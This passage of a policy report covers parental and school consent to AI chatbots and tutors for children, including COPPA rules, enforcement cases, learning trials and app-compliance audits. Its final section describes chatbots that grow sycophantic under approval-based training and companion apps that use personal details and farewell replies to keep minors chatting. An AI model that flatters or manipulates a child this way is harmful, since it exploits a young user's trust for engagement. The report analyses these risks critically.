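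*ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025), a study of privacy policies and their interfaces, reports that guidance on consent banners already calls for an unambiguous opt-in, symmetrical choices and easy withdrawal. The tests below adapt those ideas to a product that a parent decides on and a child uses. A reviewer needs two test accounts, one for a parent and one for a child.

| Test | What the reviewer does | Example of a failure |
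|---|---|---|
| Silence means no | Ignores every message for two weeks, then tries to use the product as the child | The chatbot works |
| Equal effort | Counts the screens and taps needed to accept, to refuse and to withdraw later | One tap to accept, five to refuse |
| Separate choices | Tries to accept the tutor while refusing memory, voice and role-play | One switch controls all of them |
| No loss of unrelated service | Refuses one feature, then checks everything else | Saved homework disappears |
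| A refusal lasts | Refuses, then counts new requests over three months | A prompt every Friday |
| The child is left out of it | Refuses, then reads what the product tells the child | "Ask your dad to let me remember you!" |
| Early timing | Notes how much the child can do before the parent answers | A week's free trial with a named character |

The equal-effort test needs some interpretation, because verification makes agreeing harder than refusing. A parent may have to find a payment card to say yes, but can say no by closing the message. The test should therefore apply to the choice itself, before any identity check, and to withdrawing consent. An operator that accepted two text messages as consent shouldn't demand a passport before it turns the chatbot off. Making consent too difficult is also a problem, since obstacles in the cookie experiments steered people toward privacy. The same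 happens to a mother who wants the tutor but gives up on the fourth screen, even if privacy advocates like the result.

The number of separate choices also needs a limit, because most parents faced with twenty switches would click "Accept all". It makes sense to offer a separate choice only for features that a reasonable parent might want to refuse while keeping the rest. For a chatbot, these are probably memory, voice, role-play and sharing data with other companies.

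COPPA's requirements on prior consent and data sharing cover only part of this. The Rule doesn't limit how often an operator may ask again after a parent refuses, and it doesn't address chatbots that ask a child to change the parent's mind. The FTC could try to challenge those practices as unfair or deceptive, as it did with Fortnite's defaults, but only case by case.

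## When a school consents to an AI tutor

When a school adopts an AI tutor, the company that makes it may never contact parents. The FTC lets a school authorize the collection of children's information on their parents' behalf, so one authorization can cover every child in a district.

### How a school can stand in for parents

The COPPA Rule contains no exception for schools. The practice of letting schools consent for parents goes back to a comment the FTC published with the original Rule in 1999. According to an FTC blog post, an operator may presume a school got the parents' consent if the operator has told the school how it handles children's information and the school has authorized the collection. In later guidance, reproduced by Inside Privacy (2014), FTC staff described the school as the parents' agent and said the school could give consent itself.

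A school can consent to an AI tutor only for educational purposes. The operator must collect the information for the school's benefit and for no other commercial purpose, and must tell the school fully what it collects, how it uses it and who else gets it. A school cannot authorize advertising or the building of student profiles unrelated to the service, according to the law firm Mintz (2014).

Those examples don't settle whether an AI company may train its tutor on students' conversations. Training may improve the tutor for the students who use it, but it also gives the company a better product to sell elsewhere. A district that cares whether the company does this has to address it in the contract.

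In 2024 the FTC proposed adding the school route to the Rule and defining a "school-authorized education purpose". It dropped the idea in 2025 because the Department of Education was planning to revise its own regulations on student records, and the FTC didn't want the two sets of rules to conflict. It said it would keep enforcing COPPA in schools under its existing guidance. Districts and companies therefore rely on a list of frequently asked questions, which the FTC says represents its staff's views and does not bind the agency.

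The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) gives parents the right to inspect their child's education records, and it generally requires their written consent before a school discloses identifiable information from them. One exception lets a school share records with its own officials, and the regulations allow a school to treat a contractor as an official. The contractor must do work that school employees would otherwise do, the school must directly control how the contractor uses and keeps the records, and the contractor may not pass them on without permission. Most AI tutoring contracts presumably rely on this exception, and FERPA gives parents no right to opt out of it.

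FERPA covers students of any age, and the parents' rights pass to the student at 18. COPPA covers only children under 13. In a seventh-grade class, a company may need the school's authorization under COPPA to collect what a 12-year-old types, but not what a 13-year-old types. Federal privacy law doesn't require anyone to ask either child's parents.

### The Edmodo case

The FTC's main case on school consent concerned Edmodo, a California company that ran virtual classrooms where teachers shared materials, held discussions and gave quizzes. Any teacher could open a free account and invite students, and districts could subscribe to a paid version. The company estimated that about 600,000 children under 13 used the platform in 2020, some of them in kindergarten. It collected their names and email addresses, and sometimes their birth dates and phone numbers. It also used identifiers from their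 devices to show them ads on the free version.

In May 2023 the Department of Justice, acting for the FTC, filed a complaint against Edmodo together with a settlement. According to the complaint, a teacher who signed up for the free version saw a link to Edmodo's terms of service but didn't have to open it. The terms made her "solely responsible for complying with COPPA", but this appeared at the bottom of the second page. They required her to get written consent from every parent in advance and keep the forms on file. The terms also referred to links to a sample permission slip and more information about COPPA, but the FTC noted that neither link existed.

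THE Journal's *FTC Suit Against Edmodo is a Warning Shot for Ed Tech* (2023) quotes two reasons from the complaint why Edmodo couldn't rely on the schools' authorization. Edmodo had never given schools or teachers direct notice of its practices, so they had no basis for authorizing them. It also used children's information for advertising, which a school can't approve on a parent's behalf. The complaint also alleged that Edmodo had kept children's information indefinitely until at least 2020, and that shifting its legal duties to teachers was an unfair practice in itself. This was the FTC's first unfairness claim about a company's dealings with schools.

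The settlement included a $6 million penalty, which the FTC suspended because Edmodo couldn't pay. The company had stopped operating in the United States in 2022. If it returns, it must sign a written agreement with a school before relying on the school's authorization, according to the law firm Hunton. It must use children's information only for education, delete it within a year, and stop using schools as go-betweens to collect parents' consent. It also had to delete any models or algorithms developed from information collected without valid consent.

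The order to delete models is probably the most alarming part of the case for an AI company. A tutoring company that trained its model on conversations no school had properly authorized might have to delete the model. Otherwise the case is a limited precedent for AI tutors. Edmodo could have avoided the case by sending schools a proper notice, dropping the ads and deleting old records. The FTC did not have to consider whether the product taught children anything or how it treated them.

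### From the contract to the classroom

In the 2025–26 school year, the Deer Valley school district in Arizona gave 6,000 middle school students access to Goblins, a math practice website with an AI tutor. Students could type to the tutor, draw on a virtual whiteboard, or talk with a cartoon version of their own teacher. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that teachers decided which problems to assign and to whom. The district encouraged them to use Goblins with struggling students. Some teachers assigned it to whole classes and others never used it, so two children in the same grade could have had very different amounts of AI in their math lessons without either family choosing it.

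Federal rules leave the district in charge of most of what happens before an AI tutor reaches the classroom. Suppose Maple Grove, an imaginary district of the same size, wants a similar tutor.

Maple Grove's technology director and its lawyer read the contract. The FTC suggests questions to ask the company, starting with what data it will collect and whether it will use any of that data commercially. Those questions predate AI tutors, so Maple Grove also asks whether the tutor remembers personal remarks, whether the company trains on the conversations, whether it can replace the underlying model mid-year, and what happens when a student mentions self-harm. The district has the answers written into the contract, since a salesperson's assurances are hard to enforce.

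If a teacher signs up for a free AI tutor on her own, probably nobody reads the company's terms. FTC staff have said that clicking "I agree" to those terms is typically not enough to count as a school's consent, according to Education Week (2017), but this guidance hardly helps a teacher who has never heard of it.

Maple Grove then has to decide what to tell parents. The FTC recommends that districts list on their websites every app they have consented to, according to *Data Privacy Resources*, one district's page on student privacy. A list helps, but a mother would have to go looking for it, and she wouldn't know from the name "Goblins" that her son was talking to a machine that looks like his math teacher. Maple Grove instead writes to parents in August, naming the tutor, describing the talking avatar, and explaining what the company keeps, for how long, and how to refuse.

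Many real districts seem to do less. For *Hand in Hand*, Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) asked parents what they most wanted their child's school to tell them about AI. The top three answers were how the school would protect students' privacy, when students could use AI on assignments, and what the general risks were. For each topic, only 15% to 21% of parents had received information. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, ran the survey, which included 1,018 parents of students in grades 6 to 12.

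Parents and teachers also disagree about opting out. In the same survey, 72% of parents and 43% of teachers thought parents should be able to opt their child out of a classroom AI tool before the school used it. The teachers' reluctance is understandable, because they have to find something else for the child to do. A teacher with a class of 25 can easily accommodate one student who doesn't use the tutor, but accommodating eight would amount to teaching a second lesson.

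In Maple Grove, a student whose parents refuse gets the same problems on the same website with the AI switched off, and asks the teacher or an aide for help. The district doesn't send him to the library with a worksheet, and his grade doesn't depend on using the tutor. Before signing a contract, the district should check that the company can switch the AI off for one student, because if the company can't, parents won't be able to opt out in practice.

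Schools also need to review their approval when a product changes. FTC staff told schools that their consent generally carries over from one school year to the next, which saves paperwork when a tool stays the same. But Laird and colleagues found that 24% of teachers had seen AI appear automatically in a tool they were already using. A district that approved a practice site without AI in 2023 may now have an AI tutor in its classrooms that it never decided to get. Maple Grove's contract therefore requires the company to leave new AI features off until the district turns them on.

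### What trials show about learning

A district's case for consenting on everyone's behalf depends a lot on whether the tutor helps children learn. The best-known trial suggests that this depends on how the company designs the tutor.

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) assigned about fifty classes, with nearly 1,000 students, at a large high school in Turkey to one of three conditions for four 90-minute math sessions in the fall of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practiced problems and then took an exam on similar problems without any help. During practice, one group had only books and notes. Another had a plain chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and worked much like ChatGPT. The third had a guarded tutor built on the same model. This tutor was given the correct solutions, the teachers' notes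 on common mistakes, and instructions to offer hints and withhold the answer.

| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without help (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. The guarded tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had almost no effect on exam scores.

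Students most often messaged the plain chatbot to ask for the answer. When Bastani and colleagues tested it with the same request, it was right only 51% of the time. Current models are far better at school math, so if the trial were repeated, errors would probably mislead fewer students. But students might not learn more, because the evidence in the trial pointed to copying as the main cause of the lower exam scores, and a more accurate chatbot is even more useful for copying.

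Students who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the guarded tutor overestimated how well they had done on the exam. A parent who sees only better homework would probably also overestimate how much their child had learned.

Later trials are more encouraging about the safety of AI tutors than about how much they help. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google and the math platform Eedi tested LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, with 165 students in five UK secondary schools. Students who used it did at least as well as students who chatted with human tutors. But a human tutor checked every message before it went out, which few schools that buy an AI tutor will do, and changed more than a character or two in nearly a quarter of the messages.

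Of the trials, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) comes closest to testing what an American district would buy. Over two years in 18 Tennessee middle schools, randomly assigned students used Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their daily remedial math sessions. They gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to roughly the 53rd percentile. Students gain a similar amount from Khan Academy without the AI. Nearly all the students in the trial tried Khanmigo, but the median student messaged it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they had made a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt.

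If most of the benefit comes from the practice problems, a child whose parents decline the AI probably loses very little by doing the same problems without it. A district would then have a weak case for making the tutor compulsory, though that could change if someone builds a tutor that students use more.

Goblins may be a step in that direction. Half of Deer Valley's students solved at least two problems a week with it, and they scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. But students were not randomly assigned to use Goblins, so those who used it more may simply have been more motivated.

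*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* reports the most worrying recent result, from a trial with 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. Among sections of the same course, access to the course's AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, equivalent to falling from the middle of the class to about the 36th percentile. Students also participated much less in the course's online activities. Undergraduates organize their own study time, so the result may not carry over to a supervised seventh-grade class, but it might apply to homework.

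Parents can't opt a child out of every effect of AI in a classroom. FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* describes a trial in which 193 teachers at a Turkish chain of private schools either got an AI assistant for preparing lessons or taught as usual. Students didn't have to use the AI themselves, but those whose teachers had it found their classes less interesting and enjoyable. Average test scores didn't change overall, but scores fell among students of the weaker teachers.

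The evidence is growing quickly from a small base. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review published by AI Hub for Education in November, counted 52 studies that could show cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Only five of the new ones tested AI with students in American schools. In January, researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, concluded from interviews in 50 countries and hundreds of articles that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently outweigh the benefits but are "fixable", according to Michigan Public's *The risks of AI in schools outweigh the benefits, report says* (2026). On learning alone, the trials don't support quite so negative a view of a well-designed tutor. But they suggest that a district should ask for results from exams taken without the AI, because practice scores can rise while learning falls.

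### When students bring their private lives to a school tool

The FTC's limit to educational purposes restricts what a company does with a child's information, but not what the child talks about. A 12-year-old working on fractions on a school laptop in the evening can tell the tutor that her father has moved out. The company may well be using her words only to run the tutor, but neither the school, which consented to a math tutor, nor her parents had this conversation in mind.

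In the survey by Laird and colleagues, 31% of high school students who had personal conversations with AI said they did so on a device, tool or software that their school provided. The figure includes students who open an ordinary chatbot on a school laptop, so it doesn't show how many confide in a school's tutor. Still, many of these conversations take place on equipment that schools chose and could configure differently.

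Personal use was also more common where schools used AI more. About 60% of students who reported that their school used AI in many ways said that they or a friend had turned to AI for mental health support, compared with about a quarter of students at schools with little or no AI. The figures for using AI as a friend were similar. Classroom AI isn't necessarily the cause, since students who like AI may notice more of it at school, and asking about friends inflates every figure. But it's plausible that children who get used to asking a chatbot about schoolwork find it easier to ask about personal problems.

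Companies also have a commercial reason to make tutors more like companions. It is hard to get students to talk to an AI tutor at all, and the obvious remedies are to give it a voice, a face, a warm manner and a memory. Jing Liu, who studied Goblins, suspects that its talking avatar was one reason students used it. The CHATBOT Act would exempt educational products, which would give companies another reason to describe a friendly chatbot as a tutor.

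Schools are not well prepared for what students might disclose. Only 11% of teachers said their AI training had covered what to do if using AI seemed to be harming a student's well-being. Schools also get little help from the research on learning. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026) found that causal studies had largely not examined children's emotional and social development.

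A district also has to choose between privacy and supervision. If staff see an alert whenever a student mentions self-harm, they may reach a child in time, but students lose a place they thought was private. Transcripts that the company stores on the school's behalf are probably education records, which parents can ask to read until the student turns 18. A 16-year-old who asks the tutor how to tell his parents that he is gay is unlikely to know that they might be able to read the conversation.

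The simplest answer is to limit the tutor to schoolwork. When a student makes a personal remark, it can reply kindly in a sentence or two, name a counselor or a crisis line, and return to the lesson. It can store the kinds of problems the student gets wrong but nothing about her family. The district can test these limits before signing a contract by having an adult pose as a lonely student for an afternoon.

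### Whether a district should decide for everyone

The case for letting an expert buyer consent on behalf of parents is strong. If 6,000 parents each spent four minutes reading a privacy policy the length of KidsZone's, they would spend 400 hours in total. If they did no better than the parents who saw the plain text in that experiment, only about 1,000 would pass a quiz on it. A lawyer could study the contract properly in a day. The district can also bargain. A company that wouldn't change its terms for one parent may well agree to delete transcripts after 30 days to win 6,000 students. And because every child gets the same tool, no parent has to say yes just to keep a child from falling behind.

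This assumes that the buyer is an expert. A small district may have no lawyer who knows the subject and a technology director who also handles routine repairs. Its interests also differ from those of parents, since it may accept weaker terms for a lower price or want a tutor mainly because it is short of teachers. A bad district contract affects thousands of children, far more than a parent's bad choice does. Their families can't delete the product as they could at home, because the law requires children to attend school.

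A district also can't know each child. A talking avatar might be harmless to most of a class but a bad idea for a boy who already spends his evenings with an AI girlfriend. His parents may know about this, but they have no reason to tell the district's technology director.

It makes sense to divide the decision between the district and parents. Data terms are technical and the same for every student, so the district should negotiate them and refuse products whose terms are inadequate, rather than ask each family to approve them. For a narrow tutor that the district has vetted, a clear letter to parents and an easy way to refuse seem enough. Requiring a signed form from every parent would mostly shut out children whose parents are too busy to return it.

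A district's authority comes from its job of educating children, which is a poor basis for agreeing, on a parent's behalf, to a tutor that remembers a child's troubles or presents itself as a friend. If a district wants those features at all, it should leave them off until each parent has consented.

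## Checking that operators comply, and counting the children covered

Parents and schools can rarely tell whether an operator follows the terms they accepted, because an app looks the same whether or not it is sending a child's location to an advertiser. Most evidence about compliance comes from researchers who recorded what children's apps transmit, and from the few cases regulators bring.

### What tests of children's apps found

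Reyes, Wijesekera and colleagues (2018), in *Won't Somebody Think of the Children?*, tested 5,855 free Android apps whose developers had all promised Google that they complied with COPPA. They ran each app for ten minutes on a phone that logged what the app sent and to whom, while a program called the Monkey tapped and swiped at random. The Monkey could not have passed a check on a parent's identity, so if its tapping made an app send personal information, a child's could too.

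They concluded that about 57% of the apps were potentially violating COPPA. That figure combines failures of very different seriousness, and some apps had several:

- 4.8% sent location or contact details without consent, which Reyes and colleagues called clear violations;
- 18.8% sent identifiers to companies whose own terms ban the use of their software in children's apps;
- 39% broke contractual terms meant to protect privacy, such as Google's rule against sending its resettable advertising ID along with a permanent one;
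- 40% sent personal information at least once without standard encryption.

The study doesn't establish that 57% of children's apps break the law, although people often quote the figure that way. COPPA has exceptions that the software couldn't take into account, and an app can break Google's terms without breaking the law. On the other hand, the Monkey probably missed some violations, because in a smaller trial it missed 39% of the screens that a human tester found.

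Of the apps that sent personal information, 87% had at least one version that did so within seconds of opening, before the Monkey had entered any input and before any parent could have consented.

Much of the data went out through software development kits (SDKs), packages of code from other companies that developers add to their apps to show ads or count users. Many SDKs have a setting for children's apps, but developers often didn't use it. Of 1,280 apps that used Facebook's SDK, only 75 consistently identified their users to Facebook as children. Reyes and colleagues suspected that many violations were unintentional.

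Five years later, compliance had improved a good deal. Alomar, Reardon and colleagues ran similar tests on 7,377 children's apps in 2023 (*The Effect of Platform Policies on App Privacy Compliance*).

| What the app did | Reyes and colleagues, 2018 | Alomar and colleagues, tests in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Sent the phone's advertising ID | 59% | 8.8% |
| Sent location coordinates | 3% | 0.1% |
| Sent an email address | 1.8% | 0.01% (one app) |
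| Sent personal data without encryption | 40% | 0.7% |

Between the two studies, Google barred children's apps from collecting the advertising ID and limited them to an approved list of advertising SDKs. Those rules probably explain much of the improvement, though a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effect from that of changes in Android or FTC cases. Alomar and colleagues found that 11.2% of the apps sent at least one of the main types of personal data they looked for, counting every version they tested. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 57%, which also included missing encryption and breaches of contract.

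Google's badge for apps that commit to its family policy was not a reliable sign of compliance. Of 3,684 apps with the badge, 19% sent the advertising ID, and about half of those sent it only to a Google analytics service.

Developers seem to worry more about the app store than about the FTC. In *Developers Say the Darnedest Things*, Alomar and Egelman (2022) found that most of the developers they surveyed and interviewed relied on app stores to find their privacy problems. In the later study, 60% of the 53 developers surveyed had not used technical tools to check what their apps sent before describing it on a privacy label. One said of Google's questions, "Sometimes we know the answer, sometimes we choose at random".

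General-audience services need a different test, since their duties depend on the user's age. *DiffAudit* (Figueira, Markopoulou and colleagues, 2024) compared the data sent from child, adolescent and adult test accounts on six services, including TikTok, Roblox and the language-learning app Duolingo. Before anyone had logged in, all six collected identifiers and personal information, and all but one shared them with advertising or tracking companies. After login, the services handled young users' data much as they handled adults', so children who gave their real age got little extra privacy.

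A newer figure is far worse. Pixalate (2025) reported that 99% of US-registered apps likely to be directed at children failed to obtain verifiable parental consent. This figure is harder to interpret because apps that collect no personal information don't need consent, and its meaning depends on whether Pixalate counted them. Pixalate also sells compliance analytics, so it has a commercial interest in finding violations.

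### Why chatbots are harder to audit

All of these tests look for data going to the wrong place. A chatbot has to send a child's words to its operator to reply, so the traffic looks the same whether the operator deletes transcripts after a day or keeps them for ten years and trains on them. An outside tester can compare how a chatbot treats a 9-year-old's account and a 30-year-old's, or delete a conversation and check whether the chatbot still mentions it. But the operator may still have a copy even if the chatbot doesn't mention the conversation.

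Checking what data an operator keeps and trains on requires access to its systems, usually by an auditor the operator pays. This arrangement can produce a narrow audit. European law bans platforms from showing ads based on profiling to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) reports that Meta's auditors took this to mean users whose stated age was under 18. A platform could pass that test while showing such ads to every child who had signed up as an adult.

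An auditor also needs a specific promise to check against. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five AI companion apps, found that the privacy policies of two, Linky and Nomi, let the companies use data for "any purpose". Almost no use of a transcript could breach such a policy, although the evaluation found that the wording itself violates European law. The policies were also ambiguous about whether the companies could train AI on conversations.

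### Safe-harbor programs

COPPA lets industry groups do some of the checking. A group writes guidelines at least as protective as the COPPA Rule, and if the FTC approves them, the group can certify companies that follow them. A certified company is less directly exposed to FTC enforcement, which is why these are called safe-harbor programs. Seven groups had approval in March 2018, including the ESRB and the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), an advertising industry body.

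The arrangement makes sense because the FTC can't inspect thousands of small companies, and a reviewer who sees an app before launch may catch a misconfigured SDK that the developer didn't know about. But companies choose and pay their certifier, so a strict program risks losing members to a lenient one.

Reyes and colleagues found that the 237 certified apps in their sample did no better than the rest, and possibly worse, although they had expected them to do better. About a third of the certified apps sent identifiers to companies whose terms ban use in children's apps, compared with 18.8% of the full sample. And 10.1% sent location or contact details without consent, about double the overall rate.

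That last comparison is based on only 24 apps, and a single program, TRUSTe, had certified ten of them. Without TRUSTe's apps, the rate falls to 6.6% (14 of 213), not far above the 4.8% for the full sample. The evidence suggests that certification didn't visibly help in 2018, but it is too limited to show that certification did harm.

The programs were hard to judge because only two of the seven listed the apps or developers they had certified, so the researchers had to search the web for the others' seals. In 2021 the FTC removed one of the seven, run by Aristotle International, from its approved list after warning that it might not be monitoring its members adequately. The 2025 amendments require programs to give the FTC lists of the operators they have certified and of those that have left, according to Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement as new compliance obligations take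 effect* (2026). The list of operators that have left is particularly useful because it may show which companies left after a program found fault with them. Parents would learn more if the programs also published what they had tested and how often.

CARU also reviews companies on its own initiative, and one of its cases concerned Buddy AI, an AI tutor in the form of a talking cartoon character that teaches young children English. Addae and colleagues recount that CARU found the company had neither sent parents a direct notice nor obtained verifiable consent, and that it fixed these problems only after the review. Industry self-regulation worked here in that the review led the company to change its product, but the company had skipped two of COPPA's oldest and best-known requirements while children were using the product.

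### Enforcement cases by type of failure

Regulators have brought cases over failures at nearly every stage. Most ended in settlements, so the accounts below are mainly allegations that no court has tested.

In January 2025, Cognosphere, which makes the game Genshin Impact, agreed to pay $20 million over FTC allegations that it had collected children's data without telling parents or getting their consent. The FTC said the company had failed to act even after learning that specific users were children.

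Other operators let a different company collect the data. Apitor sells robot toys that children program through an app. The FTC alleged that an outside company's SDK in the app had collected children's information without their parents' consent. The September 2025 settlement included a $500,000 penalty, which the FTC suspended, as it had Edmodo's, because Apitor couldn't pay. The same month, Disney agreed to pay $10 million over allegations that it had failed to label some children's videos on YouTube as made for kids, which let YouTube collect viewers' data for targeted advertising. The maker of an AI toy that runs on another company's model could easily repeat Apitor's mistake, because it may not know everything its supplier collects.

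Amazon's case concerned what happens after a parent withdraws permission. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $25 million over Alexa, its voice assistant. The government alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default. When parents asked it to delete the recordings, it allegedly sometimes did so but kept the written transcripts, which are the valuable part for a chatbot operator.

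In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italians' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had lacked a proper legal basis for processing users' data and had no working age check, although the company said it excluded minors. The case went further than most American ones because European law requires a legal basis for using anyone's data, so the regulator didn't first have to prove that Luka knew a particular user was a child.

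### The two TikTok cases

TikTok's case is the longest-running of these. It began with Musical.ly, an app that TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, had bought and merged into TikTok. In February 2019 the FTC alleged that Musical.ly knew young children were using the app but collected their names, email addresses and other details without parental consent. The company paid $5.7 million, then the FTC's largest penalty in a children's privacy case.

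It also accepted a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. According to *A judge won't lift the order TikTok priced at $100m* (Constantin, 2026), the decree required the company to obey COPPA, take down every video made by a child under 13, and destroy the data it had collected improperly unless parents consented. Some of the decree's reporting and record-keeping requirements run through 2029.

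In 2024 the Justice Department sued TikTok and ByteDance after another FTC investigation. The department alleged that since 2019, the year of the decree, TikTok had knowingly let children open accounts and interact with adults, and had collected and kept their data without notifying parents or getting their consent (CBS News' *TikTok to pay $400 million to settle claims*).

TikTok and the government announced a $400 million settlement on August 21, 2026. TikTok would pay $300 million immediately and the other $100 million only if a court ended the 2019 decree. The government could present the conditional payment as an extra $100 million for the public, but it also meant TikTok was willing to pay about 17 times the original penalty to end the decree.

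The Justice Department argued that TikTok had changed its ownership, management and privacy practices. ByteDance had agreed in January to a majority American-owned joint venture for the US service. The venture told the court it asks every user for a date of birth and has systems that find children under 13 who lied about their age (Shepardson, 2026, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*).

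In a tentative ruling on September 18, Judge George Wu wrote that without more detail the court "cannot determine that it constitutes a durable remedy". At a hearing three days later, he said he would not end the decree just because the Justice Department had asked him to, according to Law360's *'So What?'*.

Press accounts differ on how much of the deal the judge rejected. Law360 reports only that he refused to end the decree, whereas MediaPost's *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy* (2026) reports that he rejected the whole proposed settlement. If Law360 is right, TikTok might still pay the $300 million and remain under the decree, but if MediaPost is right, the parties need a new agreement or a trial.

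The judge seems right to have wanted evidence before ending the order early, because the government had accused the company of violating the same law while it was already under an order to obey it. Enforcement was also slow. A child who was ten when the first decree took effect was about 17 when the judge refused to lift it.

### Whether penalties are large enough

Disney's $10 million penalty was slightly less than an hour's revenue for the company, which took in about $91 billion in its 2024 fiscal year. A fairer comparison would be with what Disney earned from the mislabeled videos. Those earnings must have been a tiny part of its total revenue, and the penalty may have been substantial relative to them.

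The chance of being caught matters as much as the size of the penalty. Suppose an operator gains $2 million a year by not asking parents for consent, and has a 2% chance each year of facing a case. The penalty would have to exceed $100 million before the operator could expect to lose money by breaking the law. The real chance is probably lower for most companies. Davis Polk lists three FTC settlements from 2025. Even ten cases a year among the roughly 6,140 operators that may be subject to the Rule would give the average operator a 0.16% chance of facing one.

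Large companies face a higher risk than that, because the FTC tends to choose cases that others will notice. A settlement can also cost more than the penalty, for instance if the company must delete a model it trained on children's data. Still, a small chatbot company could reasonably conclude that the FTC will never look at it. Google's rules seem to have reached small developers better, because an app store can check every app and remove any of them without going to court.

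### An estimate of informed consent

The failures at each step compound. A rough estimate of their combined effect comes from multiplying four shares:

1. the share of child users whom the operator identifies as under 13;
2. among those, the share whose real parent it reaches and gets an answer from;
3. among those, the share whose operator complies with the rules on notice, consent and data;
4. among those, the share whose parent understands the main terms.

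The weak regime in the table relies on a typed birth date, two text messages, a plain privacy policy and very few inspections. The strong regime has age checks with limited retries, consent through an established family account, a short notice with questions, and regular audits. The count for each starts at 10,000 children under 13 who use chatbots.

| Step | Weak regime: share | Children remaining | Strong regime: share | Children remaining |
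|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child identified | 30% | 3,000 | 80% | 8,000 |
| Real parent reached | 60% | 1,800 | 85% | 6,800 |
| Operator complies | 50% | 900 | 90% | 6,120 |
| Parent understands | 20% | 180 | 55% | 3,366 |

The result is 1.8% for the weak regime and about 34% for the strong one.

These inputs are assumptions, and some are better grounded than others. The shares for identifying children and reaching parents are guesses, and 85% is generous because many parents abandon a verification process halfway. The compliance shares are loosely based on the app tests, in which 43% of apps raised no concern in 2018 and 89% sent none of the main types of personal data in 2023. Nobody has run comparable tests on chatbots. The shares for understanding are close to the KidsZone experiment's results for its plain policy and its best design. If every share in the strong regime were ten percentage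 points lower, the result would fall from 34% to 19%.

Even so, the arithmetic is useful for deciding what to fix. Better identification and better notices would help most, each multiplying the weak regime's result by about 2.7. Better compliance would multiply it by 1.8, and reaching more real parents by 1.4. If a country adopted the whole strong regime but kept the typed birth date, the result would be about 13%. Even if the first three steps worked perfectly, the result could not exceed 55%, the share of parents who understand the notice.

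Each share after the first must count only the children who got through the earlier steps. For example, two operators might each have 5,000 child users. The first identifies 90% of them and follows every rule, while the second identifies 10% and follows none. Of the 10,000 children, 4,500 get through both steps, or 45%. Multiplying the share of all children identified (50%) by the share of operators that comply (50%) would give only 25%. The estimate should also count children rather than companies. If the second operator had 50,000 child users, half the operators would still comply, but only about 8% of the children would get through both steps.

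The estimate measures how often a parent can give informed consent, not how many children are safe. It leaves out a child whose mother refuses a chatbot without understanding anything about it, even though her refusal keeps the child away from it. It also leaves out a child whom the operator never identified but who uses a product that has no memory or romantic role-play for anyone. Some of the 3,366 children it counts in the strong regime could still get dangerous advice from a chatbot that their parents understood fairly well and approved.

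## What persuasive and relationship-forming AI does to minors

A parent could understand and approve everything a chatbot company does with data and still have little idea how months of conversation might affect a child. Most of the evidence on these effects comes from experiments on adults, and the rest comes from children and from adults posing as children.

### How a chatbot comes to seem like a friend

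A language model doesn't remember earlier conversations, so a companion app saves notes about them. When a child sends a message, the app combines it with those notes and a description of the character ("Luna, 16, loyal, a bit sarcastic"), and the model writes a reply that fits all three. If the notes about a ten-year-old include "hamster died Tuesday, nervous about seeing Emma", Luna can ask her on Thursday how it went with Emma, and it seems to the child that Luna has been thinking about her.

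A chatbot's wording adds to the effect. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) describes a "relational" style, in which a chatbot speaks in the first person, makes small talk and promises to be there. The paper draws on the theory that people who want company more readily attribute a mind to whatever answers them. A child may also confide more in a chatbot that seems to care, which gives the app more notes about the child and makes its next reply more personal.

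Flattery can come from the way developers train chatbots. Developers typically ask people which of two replies is better, train a second model to predict those choices, and adjust the chatbot to produce replies the second model scores highly. People often prefer a reply that agrees with them, so the chatbot becomes more agreeable without anyone intending it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT conspicuously flattering, and said that training on users' thumbs-up ratings had probably contributed. If a 12-year-old writes that everyone in her class hates her, a good friend would ask whether everyone really does, but a chatbot trained on approval may be more likely to agree and sympathize.

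A chatbot can also adapt to an individual child. For a boy who is ashamed of his reading and loves soccer, it can explain a hard paragraph with a story about a goalkeeper. It could use the same two facts to persuade him to buy something or stay up another half hour.

Companies often gain when a minor keeps chatting. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, point out that many companion apps earn money from advertising, subscriptions or in-app purchases, all of which reward longer use. A company can test two versions of a character and keep the one that holds users longer, without asking why it does. But each reply uses computing power that the company has to pay for, so a company that charges a flat monthly fee may prefer customers who renew but chat little.

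### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

When users say goodbye before closing a chatbot, they give the app one more chance to keep them from leaving. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of the longest ones.

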